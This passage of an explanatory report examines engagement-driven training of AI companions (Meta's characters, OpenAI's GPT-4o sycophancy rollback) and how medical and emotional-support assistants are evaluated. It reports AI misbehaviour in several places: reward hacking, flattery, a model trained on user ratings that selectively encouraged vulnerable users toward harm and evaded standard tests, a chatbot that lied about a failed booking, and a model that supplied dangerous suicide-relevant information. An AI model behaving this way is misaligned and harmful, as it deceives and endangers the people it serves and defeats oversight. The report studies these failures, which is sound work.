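The graphs run from version 1 to version 15, but the detailed results list preachy tone only for versions 3 to 6 and sentiment only for versions 1 to 8. The quoted 30.9% fall in preachy tone and 33.2% rise in sentiment match those shorter periods exactly. Most of this change in tone therefore came before the largest engagement gains, so it cannot explain them. A separate measure of answers without a preachy tone did keep improving, from 76.3% in version 4 to 94.9% in version 11.

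Some general abilities suffered. The table compares version 7 and a later version with the parent model.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 95.1 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 68.0 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 86.0 | 66.6 | 55.8 |

Nie and colleagues compare only version 7 with the parent in their main results. Meta finished that version a week before the public launch, so its scores do not describe the models most users talked to. By version 14, scores had recovered completely in knowledge and about halfway in competition maths, but had got worse in programming.

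The engagement target itself may not have caused these losses. Meta did not train a second copy on the same conversations with a different reward, and fine-tuning on chat can weaken other skills whatever the aim. The losses matter less in a companion, which rarely has to write code, than they would if the company offered the same model as a homework helper.

### Why version 12 failed

In version 12's live A/B test, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%, although it had looked like the best model yet before the test. On users' messages, the reward model had scored its replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time.

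A reward model only estimates how engaging people will find a reply, and it is least reliable for replies unlike those in its training data. Reinforcement learning trains the companion to produce replies that score highly. Some score highly because people would like them, and others because the reward model overrates them. The more strongly the companion is optimised for the score, the more overrated replies it produces. Researchers call this reward-model overfitting or reward hacking.

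Meta's reward models made many errors. One trained on data up to mid-November 2024 matched the annotators' choice in only 54.6% of the live-chat comparisons collected by late December, barely better than chance. After the researchers added the December data, accuracy on those comparisons rose to 66.9%. What counts as engaging evidently changes with the users, the characters and the model itself, so the reward model goes out of date within weeks. The annotators also often disagree with one another.

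One warning sign was that the reward model preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time on internal testers' messages, 27 points below its win rate on users' messages. Nie and colleagues now watch for such gaps and recommend keeping win rates below 65%, ideally near 60%. They write that the later versions kept to this limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on users' messages and had the best breadth lift of all. In these eight tests, the gap between the two win rates separates the failure from the successes much better than the 65% limit does.

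Meta caught this failure because engagement fell. If a model had learned to flatter people and they had chatted more as a result, the model would have counted as a success under the same safeguard.

### What Meta did not measure

The paper has no measure of whether the characters tell users the truth in conversation. The knowledge and maths tests are a poor substitute, as the warmth experiment showed. Nie and colleagues mention sycophancy as a danger of thumbs-up data but do not report a test for it.

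They report nothing on emotional dependence, loneliness or wellbeing either, although they describe the product as serving "entertainment, social connections and well-being". "Positive sentiment" describes the tone of the character's replies, not the user's mood. A week is too short to show whether someone has started to see less of their friends.

On safety, the researchers mainly describe their process: automatic filters, human review and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They don't report how often replies were harmful.

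The imaginary companion in the first section, which ignored a user's remark about stopping their tablets, could score well on most of Meta's measures. It replied in a friendly, cooperative way, without lecturing, and invited another message.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Flattery became a problem in ChatGPT, which was trained partly on users' approval, after an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but many people use it for personal conversation. OpenAI has explained in some detail how the update went wrong.

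According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of a user, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

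A small weight on users' ratings can be enough to change which answer wins. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, the honest answer wins easily. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 and the flattering one gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. Training now favours flattery, although the main signal still carries most of the weight. (The numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its own.)

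Before launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the updated model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because the users had responded well, and now calls that the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

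OpenAI's admission is valuable evidence because the company had access to the training data and little to gain from making it. But it does not isolate the cause, since OpenAI made several changes at once and writes only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed users kept coming back. The Star's reprint, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), adds that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The April update cannot have caused those earlier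 conversations, so withdrawing it did not necessarily remove their cause.

### Training on approval from a few vulnerable users

OpenAI's update flattered so many people that the company noticed within days. A model that behaves badly only with the users who reward it would be much harder to catch, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that training can produce such a model.

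Researchers repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small chat model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user talks to a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use or violence. When all the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, it learned to do so within a few rounds.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond that way. These users' background notes implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users' notes implied that they were independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

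A companion trained on user ratings can learn to give most people good advice and vulnerable people harmful encouragement, because that combination can get the highest average rating. Suppose good advice gets an average rating of 0.8 from ordinary users and 0.3 from vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement gets 0.1 and 0.9. If 2% of users are vulnerable, good advice for everyone averages 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790, and harmful encouragement for everyone averages 0.116. Good advice for ordinary users and harmful encouragement for vulnerable ones averages 0.802. This is only 0.012 higher than good advice for everyone, so the company's average satisfaction score barely changes, but training can still pick up the gain from conversations with vulnerable users.

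Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved some of the test scores. A company could easily mistake the better scores for proof that it had fixed the model.

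Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In a booking task, a chatbot had learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. With the filter, it stopped lying but instead talked users out of the trip so that the failure would not come up.

The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers instructed the vulnerable ones to reward bad advice. Nobody knows what share of real users do the same, or how clearly their messages identify them. The experiment shows that such training can teach a model to single out such users even when they are rare, but it is not evidence that any companion on sale does so. Meta's method also differs because most of its reward comes from annotators who judge other people's conversations, and a model cannot tailor a reply to an annotator it knows nothing about.

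*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a similar trade-off for social media posts, again with simulated audiences. Training that raised engagement by 7.5% came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Writing posts for a crowd is rather different from keeping one person company, so the size of that effect is weak evidence about companions.

### The makers' case

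Companies have good reasons to train on what users like. General assistants often refuse harmless requests or lecture the user, which irritates people who want a story or companionship. Meta's training reduced both habits. On users' messages, needless refusals fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15, according to the detailed results (the paper's text gives lower figures). The characters also got better at staying in the roles their creators wrote, breaking their instructions in 26.6% of test replies in version 2 but only 5.8% in version 8.

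People may also come back because the product is good. Chai's results fit this, since the replies that brought users back were mainly those they did not want to replace. OpenAI makes the same argument about ChatGPT in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It says that it cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do, but that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness.

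The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success at OpenAI. These rates do not show whether people came back because they found the product useful or because they could not stay away. Asking people what they like does not fully solve the problem. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), users trusted sycophantic models more, and some participants in the focus groups of *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) felt drawn to flattery even when they recognised it.

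Makers have a stronger argument when they say that adults may choose entertainment that does them no particular good, just as people read novels without expecting better health. The argument is weaker when makers also offer the product as support for lonely or distressed people, because they are then claiming a benefit that engagement does not measure.

### From engagement to harm

Some researchers see the harm as a predictable result of the training target. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues that objectives that reward engagement, agreement and satisfaction are a common cause of emotional harm from chatbots. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of optimising models for wellbeing, similarly argues about sycophancy that when people reward affirmation, a model learns to treat comforting someone as the same thing as agreeing with them.

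The argument that training for engagement harms users has two steps. The first is that such training makes a model more flattering, less honest or more manipulative. Williams and colleagues showed this in simulation, and OpenAI's account makes it plausible for a real product. For Meta's characters it is an inference, because the A/B tests show only that people used them more. The second step is that such behaviour leaves users worse off. This requires evidence about the users themselves, which the section on testing companions discusses.

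A maker could test both steps directly. It would train two copies of one parent model on the same conversations, rewarding engagement in one and honest, useful replies in the other, and check each for sycophancy. It would then randomly assign volunteers to use one of the copies for several months, and measure their wellbeing and reliance on the chatbot as well as how often they visit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials close to this second part. The trials used five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, the model Meta started from, that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Meta already has the parent model, the conversations and the means to assign users at random, so it would mainly need to add a measure of how those users are doing.

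## How to compare a medical assistant with a general one

A hospital choosing between a medical assistant and a general one needs to compare the finished products, including their prompts, document searches and filters. Whether medical training improved a model is a separate question that only a comparison with the parent model can answer. The best-known comparison of finished products is *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, published in Nature Medicine in June 2026. Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues, mostly at NYU Langone Health in New York, compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

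The general models did better on all three tests. OpenEvidence called on the journal to retract the paper, and within weeks another group published a comparison in which OpenEvidence did best.

### The three tests

The first test used 500 questions from MedQA, a public collection of US medical licensing-exam questions that are multiple-choice and so easy to mark. According to the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the paper, a language model and a simple text-matching program each identified every system's final choice, and the researchers checked any disagreements by hand. MedQA measures medical knowledge. Systems get no credit for asking about missing details, because each question contains everything needed to answer it.

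The second test used 500 items from HealthBench, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The full benchmark has 5,000 realistic health conversations on seven themes, as *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes. The system under test writes the next reply, and a judge model compares the reply with a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the judge decides only whether the reply meets it. The score for one conversation is

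score = points earned ÷ total positive points available

Suppose someone writes that their father's face is drooping on one side and his speech is slurred, and asks whether he should lie down. The criteria and answers below are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises calling an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | No |
| Advises noting when the symptoms began | +6 | No | Yes |
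| Explains that these can be signs of a stroke | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests giving aspirin, which is dangerous if the brain is bleeding | −8 | Yes | No |

Answer A earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 of the 20 available points, or 30%. Answer B earns 10 points, or 50%, although it never mentions an ambulance. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the benchmark averages the scores of all conversations, giving each the same weight, and reports a negative average as zero. A good average can therefore include some dangerous replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that the leading models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower and they were still unreliable in emergencies.

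For the third test, the researchers took 100 anonymised questions that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's private version of GPT during routine care. Twelve US physicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, with three physicians grading each answer. They scored correctness, completeness, safety and clarity for clinicians from 1 to 4, and separately flagged harmful content and hallucinations. The researchers also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, because clinicians routinely come across it.

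The table gives the paper's main scores. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports the same figures for the first two tests.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenEvidence | UpToDate Expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (% correct) | 94.2 | 97.4 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| HealthBench (out of 100) | 88 | 79.3 | 77 | 62.6 | 61.3 |
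| Real clinical queries (average grade, 1 to 4) | 3.54 | 3.62 | 3.52 | 3.24 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Gemini and GPT had a clear lead over OpenEvidence, but Claude answered only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence did. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger.

On the real queries, the smallest gap between a general model and a medical tool is 0.28 of a grade, equivalent to physicians marking the tool one grade lower in 28 of every 100 ratings. Google's free AI Overview averaged 3.27, about the same as the two medical tools. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, but its correctness was comparable with the others', so the researchers blame its communication rather than its knowledge.

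All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the medical tools overall. They agreed much less about individual answers. Two grades for the same answer were within one point about nine times in ten, but this is weak evidence of agreement because most grades were 3 or 4.

### The dispute over the results

AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'* reports that OpenEvidence publicly attacked the paper within days or weeks of publication, alleging bias and "irredeemable" flaws in its methods. Peer reviewers had already raised several of the same objections, and the researchers had changed the study in response.

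The most serious concern is contamination. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so any of the models may have been trained on the questions and answers. This is perhaps more likely for general models, because their makers update them often and train them on much of the web. The researchers therefore added the 100 hospital queries, which nobody outside NYU had seen. The general models led on those too.

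Contamination also weakens OpenEvidence's own claims. The company had advertised a score of 100% on licensing-exam questions before the study, and in September 2026 it announced that Darwin, a new model available only to research and institutional partners, had answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that the general models in the company's test scored almost as high, with 99.7% for Claude Fable 5, 99.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Darwin beat Claude by two questions. Whatever the cause, the scores are now too close for MedQA to distinguish between the best systems.

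Using AI judges is a problem mainly for the HealthBench result. An earlier version of the study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used one OpenAI model to grade another OpenAI model's answers on OpenAI's benchmark. A reviewer called this circular. The researchers switched to a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but these were the same general models they were testing. The reviewer was still not satisfied, and the researchers agreed that the physicians' grades should count as the main evidence.

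Every product's HealthBench score fell by 9 to 14 points between the two versions, even though the general models were newer. HealthBench scores evidently depend heavily on how they are marked, but the general models led clearly under both methods.

OpenAI created HealthBench, and this may have helped its model GPT-5.2, which scored highest on it. The paper now acknowledges this. But it doesn't easily explain why Google's and Anthropic's models also beat both medical tools by more than 14 points.

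Spichak reports that Wolters Kluwer, which makes UpToDate, criticised the hospital queries as a "limited, non-reproducible sample" without a rigorous reference standard. This criticism is largely fair. The queries came from one hospital, and the physicians graded by their own judgement rather than against agreed answers. The researchers published the grading rubric and some sample questions but not the full set, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Publishing the full set would have let future models train on it. A hundred queries are enough to show a difference in average grades that appears in every physician's ratings, but far too few to compare rare and dangerous errors.

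Reviewers also objected that the researchers typed questions into the medical tools' web pages by hand but reached the general models through an API, which lets one program use another directly. A web page may add hidden instructions or limit the length of an answer. The researchers replied that the medical tools had no public API. They also declined a suggestion to match the length and format of the answers, because clinicians have to use the answers as the product presents them. This made the study a better test of the products but a worse test of their medical content.

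Another weakness is that the answers are old. Prasad, in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, calls the paper obsolete because at least four months passed between the last tests and publication. The medical tools' MedQA answers are even older. Their scores are identical in both versions of the study, so the researchers evidently reused answers from autumn 2025 and compared them with those of general models from February 2026. The gap probably made little difference to the MedQA result, since GPT-5 had already beaten OpenEvidence by 6.6 points in the earlier version, but the result can't be used to judge how the products compare now.

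Finally, OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company claimed on X that the researchers had asked for an API to power a competing medical assistant at NYU, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann told Spichak that the authors stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests as the hospital and the journal require. He declined to comment further, and the public statements aren't enough to establish whether there was an undisclosed conflict.

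The earlier version discloses that Oermann consults for Google, whose model did best on two of the three tests. Such an interest is a good reason to check a result, but it doesn't make the result wrong. Blind grading limits bias in the marking, but not in the choice of questions.

### The study that OpenEvidence won

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that US physicians had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. The judges were 149 practising physicians, who were given questions from their own specialties. For each question, a physician saw answers from two of the four tools, chosen at random and shown side by side with the names hidden. The physician then judged which answer was better, or whether they were about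 equal, on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

The researchers reported the results as

win difference = share of comparisons won − share lost

Physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 for accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and judged the two about equal in the rest, which gives OpenEvidence a win difference of 30.3 points. Its average win difference against its three rivals was 24.7 points for accuracy and 38.8 for quality of sources. None of the general models had a clear positive result on any of the five measures.

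OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection for this study, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. But none of the authors works for the company, and the statistician fixed the analysis plan in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. The researchers have released all the questions, answers and ratings, so their result is easier to check than NYU's.

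The study has weaknesses that such safeguards can't remove. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. About half of those already had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's accuracy lead was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the others, so familiarity may have widened the lead but can't explain all of it.

The physicians also worked fast, finishing half of the comparisons in 127 seconds or less. That is enough time to form an opinion on two answers but not to look up the evidence. In the main analysis, they rated the quality of the sources without seeing any citations, presumably going by the guidelines and trials that the text mentioned. Longer answers did better. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons, which may have contributed to its last place. But OpenEvidence stayed ahead even when its answer was shorter.

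The two studies differ in most of the ways that could affect the outcome:

| | Nature Medicine paper | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the real questions came from | NYU Langone's private version of GPT | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12, with no known matching by specialty | 149, matched by specialty |
| Method of marking | Each answer alone, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
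| Access to OpenEvidence | Web page | API |
| Latest test of OpenEvidence | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Best results | General models | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the questions came from people who had chosen one kind of tool, and that kind of tool did better. Physicians may well use OpenEvidence to look up evidence and a general model for other tasks. Feng and colleagues also left out follow-up questions and requests to translate, summarise or write documents, so a hospital that wants help with those tasks can learn little from their result.

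The source of the questions can't be the only explanation. Feng and colleagues also had physicians compare answers to 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence led there too, by 14.1 points on accuracy. In the Nature Medicine paper, OpenEvidence did badly on the same benchmark when AI judges marked the answers against rubrics. The opposite results could come from the marking method, improvements to OpenEvidence or the way the researchers accessed it. Feng and colleagues used the API because copying an answer from a web page can damage its layout or cut it short. The same problem might have contributed to OpenEvidence's low grade for clarity at NYU.

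Feng and colleagues then gave the same pairs of answers to the three general models to judge. The models usually agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so AI judges don't always favour general models. But their rankings of the other systems differed from the physicians', and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers on accuracy and usefulness. Combining the three judges did not help, as their average score was −0.067 on a scale from −1 (the reverse of the physicians' ranking) to 1 (the same ranking). A buyer who wants to save money with an AI judge should first check it against clinicians on a sample of the same questions.

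Ghassemi, the MIT researcher, told Spichak that overall grading by physicians favours general models because these models are more fluent and conversational. That may be true, but the physicians in the second study also graded on overall impression, and they preferred OpenEvidence.

### How retrieval helps and hurts

Both studies compare medical products built around selected sources with general models that search more widely. The general models could search the web, so neither study compares a system that uses retrieval with one that relies on memory.

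The main advantage of a selected collection is that the user can trace an answer to a known source. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed no invented references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. This is an excellent result, since language models have often invented references. But they did not test whether the references supported the claims, and a real paper can be cited for something it doesn't contain.

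Retrieval can hurt when it finds the wrong passages. A typical system turns the question and every passage in the collection into lists of numbers, called vectors, and ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the vector for the question and d is the one for the passage. The result is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction, which usually means the texts cover the same subject. It doesn't measure whether the passage is right, recent or based on a good trial.

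Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* shows how this could mislead a doctor after research overturns an established treatment. For years, cardiologists routinely used stents to open blocked arteries in patients with stable chest pain. A trial called COURAGE then challenged the practice, but most existing papers still supported it. Suppose a collection has 40 papers in favour of stents and four against, all equally close to the question. If the system retrieves ten, it will find, on average, about nine in favour and one against. The model may then combine them into a confident answer without mentioning that they conflict. Sensible Medicine cites research by Javadi and colleagues in which contradictory documents lowered accuracy by up to 20%.

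A better system can give more weight to recent papers and strong study designs, and both UpToDate and OpenEvidence do more than rank by similarity. UpToDate's editors have already weighed the evidence in the topics that its assistant searches. OpenEvidence (2026) says it now shows a grade for the strength of the evidence behind each answer. This grade helps a doctor judge the cited studies, but the model can still misread a strong study or apply it to the wrong patient. Oermann says in an article reposted by *DAILY NEWS CLIP* that retrieval can pick the wrong references and that its benefits need testing.

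A restricted scope also makes a product decline more questions. UpToDate Expert AI declined 19% of the hospital queries at NYU, while OpenEvidence and the three general models each declined 1% to 3%. Declining is right when the collection has no answer, because the alternative may be a guess. But it is a nuisance to a doctor if the answer is well known and just isn't in the collection.

How a comparison scores declined questions can change the ranking. If refusals are left out, a tool that declines 19 of 100 questions and averages 3.6 on the other 81 would match the general models at NYU. Counting each refusal as the lowest grade, 1, would lower its average to 3.1. A buyer can't tell from either average whether the tool was right to decline, so someone has to read the 19 questions.

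These strengths and weaknesses may be why some doctors use both kinds of product. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre and took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

### Running a fair comparison

The buyer should first write down who will use the product and for what, then collect questions from those people before anyone chooses a tool. For example, clinicians could note every question that comes up during a week of work. This avoids the bias in both studies. If clinicians will ask follow-up questions or paste in messy notes, the test should include those too. A few questions should lack a vital detail or have no good answer, to check whether the system asks for the missing detail or admits that it has no good answer.

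The buyer should then ask both systems the same questions on the same days, with each system set up as staff would use it. The general assistant should have web search and a short instruction that it is helping a clinician, because the vendor has already given the medical assistant similar instructions. The buyer should save every answer with the date and, where possible, the model version.

Two or more clinicians from the relevant specialty should grade each answer without knowing which system wrote it. Somebody needs to remove names, logos and other clues, and shuffle the order. Citations may also reveal the product, so it makes sense to grade the text without them first. A clinician then opens the cited sources for a sample of important claims and records whether they support each claim. Speed and cost also matter to a hospital, which can measure them during the same test.

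The graders should agree beforehand on what counts as a severe error. One workable definition is an error that could cause death, lasting harm or an emergency admission if someone followed the answer. The definition should include omissions, because an answer can leave out an important warning without saying anything false. After the study, the NYU researchers sorted physicians' notes on low-scoring answers and found that the most common problems were incomplete clinical content and missing safety information.

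Severe errors need a separate count because an average can hide them. The results below are invented:

| Result on 100 questions | Medical tool | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 74 | 85 |
| Minor error or omission | 10 | 12 |
| Severe error | 0 | 3 |
| Declined | 16 | 0 |

The general assistant gives more good answers and would score higher on most averages. A hospital might still prefer the medical tool because when it fails here, the doctor has to consult another source but isn't given dangerous advice. But three severe errors are too few to show that the medical tool is safer. If the two systems were equally likely to make each error, the same system would make all three one time in four.

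#### How sure can a buyer be about a gap?

Chance affects large tests as well. On MedQA, GPT-5.2 got 94.2% of 500 questions right and OpenEvidence 89.6%, a gap of 4.6 percentage points. If each system had answered its own random sample of 500 questions, the standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it varies by chance, would be

√(0.942 × 0.058 ÷ 500 + 0.896 × 0.104 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 points

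A rough 95% interval for the gap, 1.96 standard errors either side, is 1.2 to 8.0 points. So GPT-5.2 was probably better on questions like these, but its true lead could be trivial or substantial.

This calculation is only approximate because both systems answered the same questions. As in a comparison with a parent model, the questions that only one of them got right matter most. GPT-5.2 got 29 questions wrong and OpenEvidence 52. Suppose, for illustration, that they shared 17 of those mistakes. OpenEvidence would then have missed 35 questions that GPT-5.2 got right, and GPT-5.2 would have missed 12 that OpenEvidence got right. The gap is still 4.6 points, but the interval narrows to about 1.9 to 7.3. To calculate this narrower interval, a buyer needs both systems' results on every question, not just the vendor's two percentages.

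Neither interval allows for contamination, old versions or a poor choice of questions. It describes only the luck of the draw.

#### How much comfort is a perfect safety record?

As with harmful requests, an assistant that makes no severe errors on 100 questions could still have a true error rate of about 3%. If the true rate is p and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in 100 questions is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 3%. In a hospital where clinicians ask 200 questions a day, a 3% rate would mean about six severe errors a day.

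After n questions with no severe error found, the upper limit on the severe error rate is about 3 ÷ n. To bring that limit down to one in a thousand, the hospital would need around 3,000 questions without a severe error. This assumes that graders notice every severe error. If they catch only half, the limit after 100 questions with no severe error found is about 6%.

The NYU safety result needs the same caution. The researchers found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or hallucinations, but a test of 100 queries could easily miss a real difference in rare errors. Few hospitals can have specialists grade thousands of answers, so a more practical option is to add a separate set of questions on which mistakes are both likely and dangerous, such as doses for patients with failing kidneys or drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy. This finds more errors for the same effort,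 although the error rate will be higher than in everyday use. The safety tests with harmful requests described earlier are still necessary.

### A good answer is not yet a good outcome

Both studies graded what the system wrote but did not test what a doctor or patient would do with it. OpenEvidence noted, when discussing its September results, that benchmarks test models working alone, while doctors use them to support their own judgement. The company had earlier publicised a different kind of evidence from NOHARM, a study by a research network led by Stanford and Harvard physicians. In one part, physicians who could use any tool chose OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their responses and all other external AI chatbots combined for 19.8%. This is good evidence that doctors like the product, but not that it improved their decisions.

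Ghassemi told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Rodman replied, in effect, that nobody expects this of a reference work. His argument is reasonable for a tool that a trained doctor consults, because the doctor knows which details to give and can reject a bad answer, but it is much less convincing for a product meant for patients.

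In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name a possible condition and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use at home.

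The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3% when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

The models had the medical knowledge, but much of it was lost in conversation. People left out symptoms that mattered, and the models did not always prompt for them. In many conversations a model's reply included a relevant condition, often among several others, but the person failed to pick it out. Neither exam-style questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

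The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. The participants were acting out a scenario instead of describing their own pain. But a higher exam score would not by itself fix either problem. If a product is for patients, the buyer should have people like those patients use it without help from the testers, and record what the users decide to do.

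## How to test an assistant meant for companionship or emotional support

Nobody can mark a companion's reply to "I don't feel like seeing anyone this weekend" right or wrong, as a clinician usually can with an answer about a drug dose. Sympathy may suit a person who has had a tiring week, but someone who has written the same thing for two months may need a nudge to ring a friend.

Harm can also build up even when no single reply is bad. A companion might answer kindly every evening while its user gradually stops seeing other people, and a tester who reads one evening's conversation would find nothing wrong. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) calls for assessing chatbot safety by trajectories instead of end points.

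Frequent use and high satisfaction do not show that an assistant helps its users. In the trial reported in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression received either an AI app or digital workbooks. Both taught CBT, a talking therapy that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. People used the app more than twice as often as the workbooks, but symptoms improved about equally in both groups over six weeks. According to *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), satisfaction surveys and empathy ratings are among the most common measures of mental health chatbots, but they do not show whether a system is clinically safe.

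### Scripted conversations

A tester can work around the lack of a right answer by choosing situations in which some replies are clearly wrong. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) did this in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* by giving ten messages to general models, commercial therapy chatbots and 16 human therapists.

A psychiatrist on the team helped write two messages for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. Each message shows the symptom without naming it. In one, a person who has just lost their job asks a factual question whose answer could help with a suicide attempt. In another, the user mentions in passing that they are dead, a delusion that psychiatrists encounter.

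Each message has its own yes-or-no question for marking the reply, based on clinical guidelines. One such question is whether the reply tells the user that they are probably alive. GPT-4o marked the general models' replies, and on a sample of 100, its marks agreed almost perfectly with those of a mental health practitioner and a computer scientist.

The therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, compared with below 80% for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 models and about 50% for the five commercial chatbots. The commercial chatbots were Pi, Serena, Noni (from the therapy platform 7 Cups) and two characters called "Therapist", one on Character.ai and one in OpenAI's GPT Store. Noni did worst, at around 40%.

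The general models handled mania well and responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. When the user claimed to be dead, every general model asked to hear more and none corrected the belief. GPT-4o's reply to the person who had lost their job would have passed a check for empathy or a referral, because it expressed sympathy and suggested a mental health professional, but it then supplied the dangerous information.

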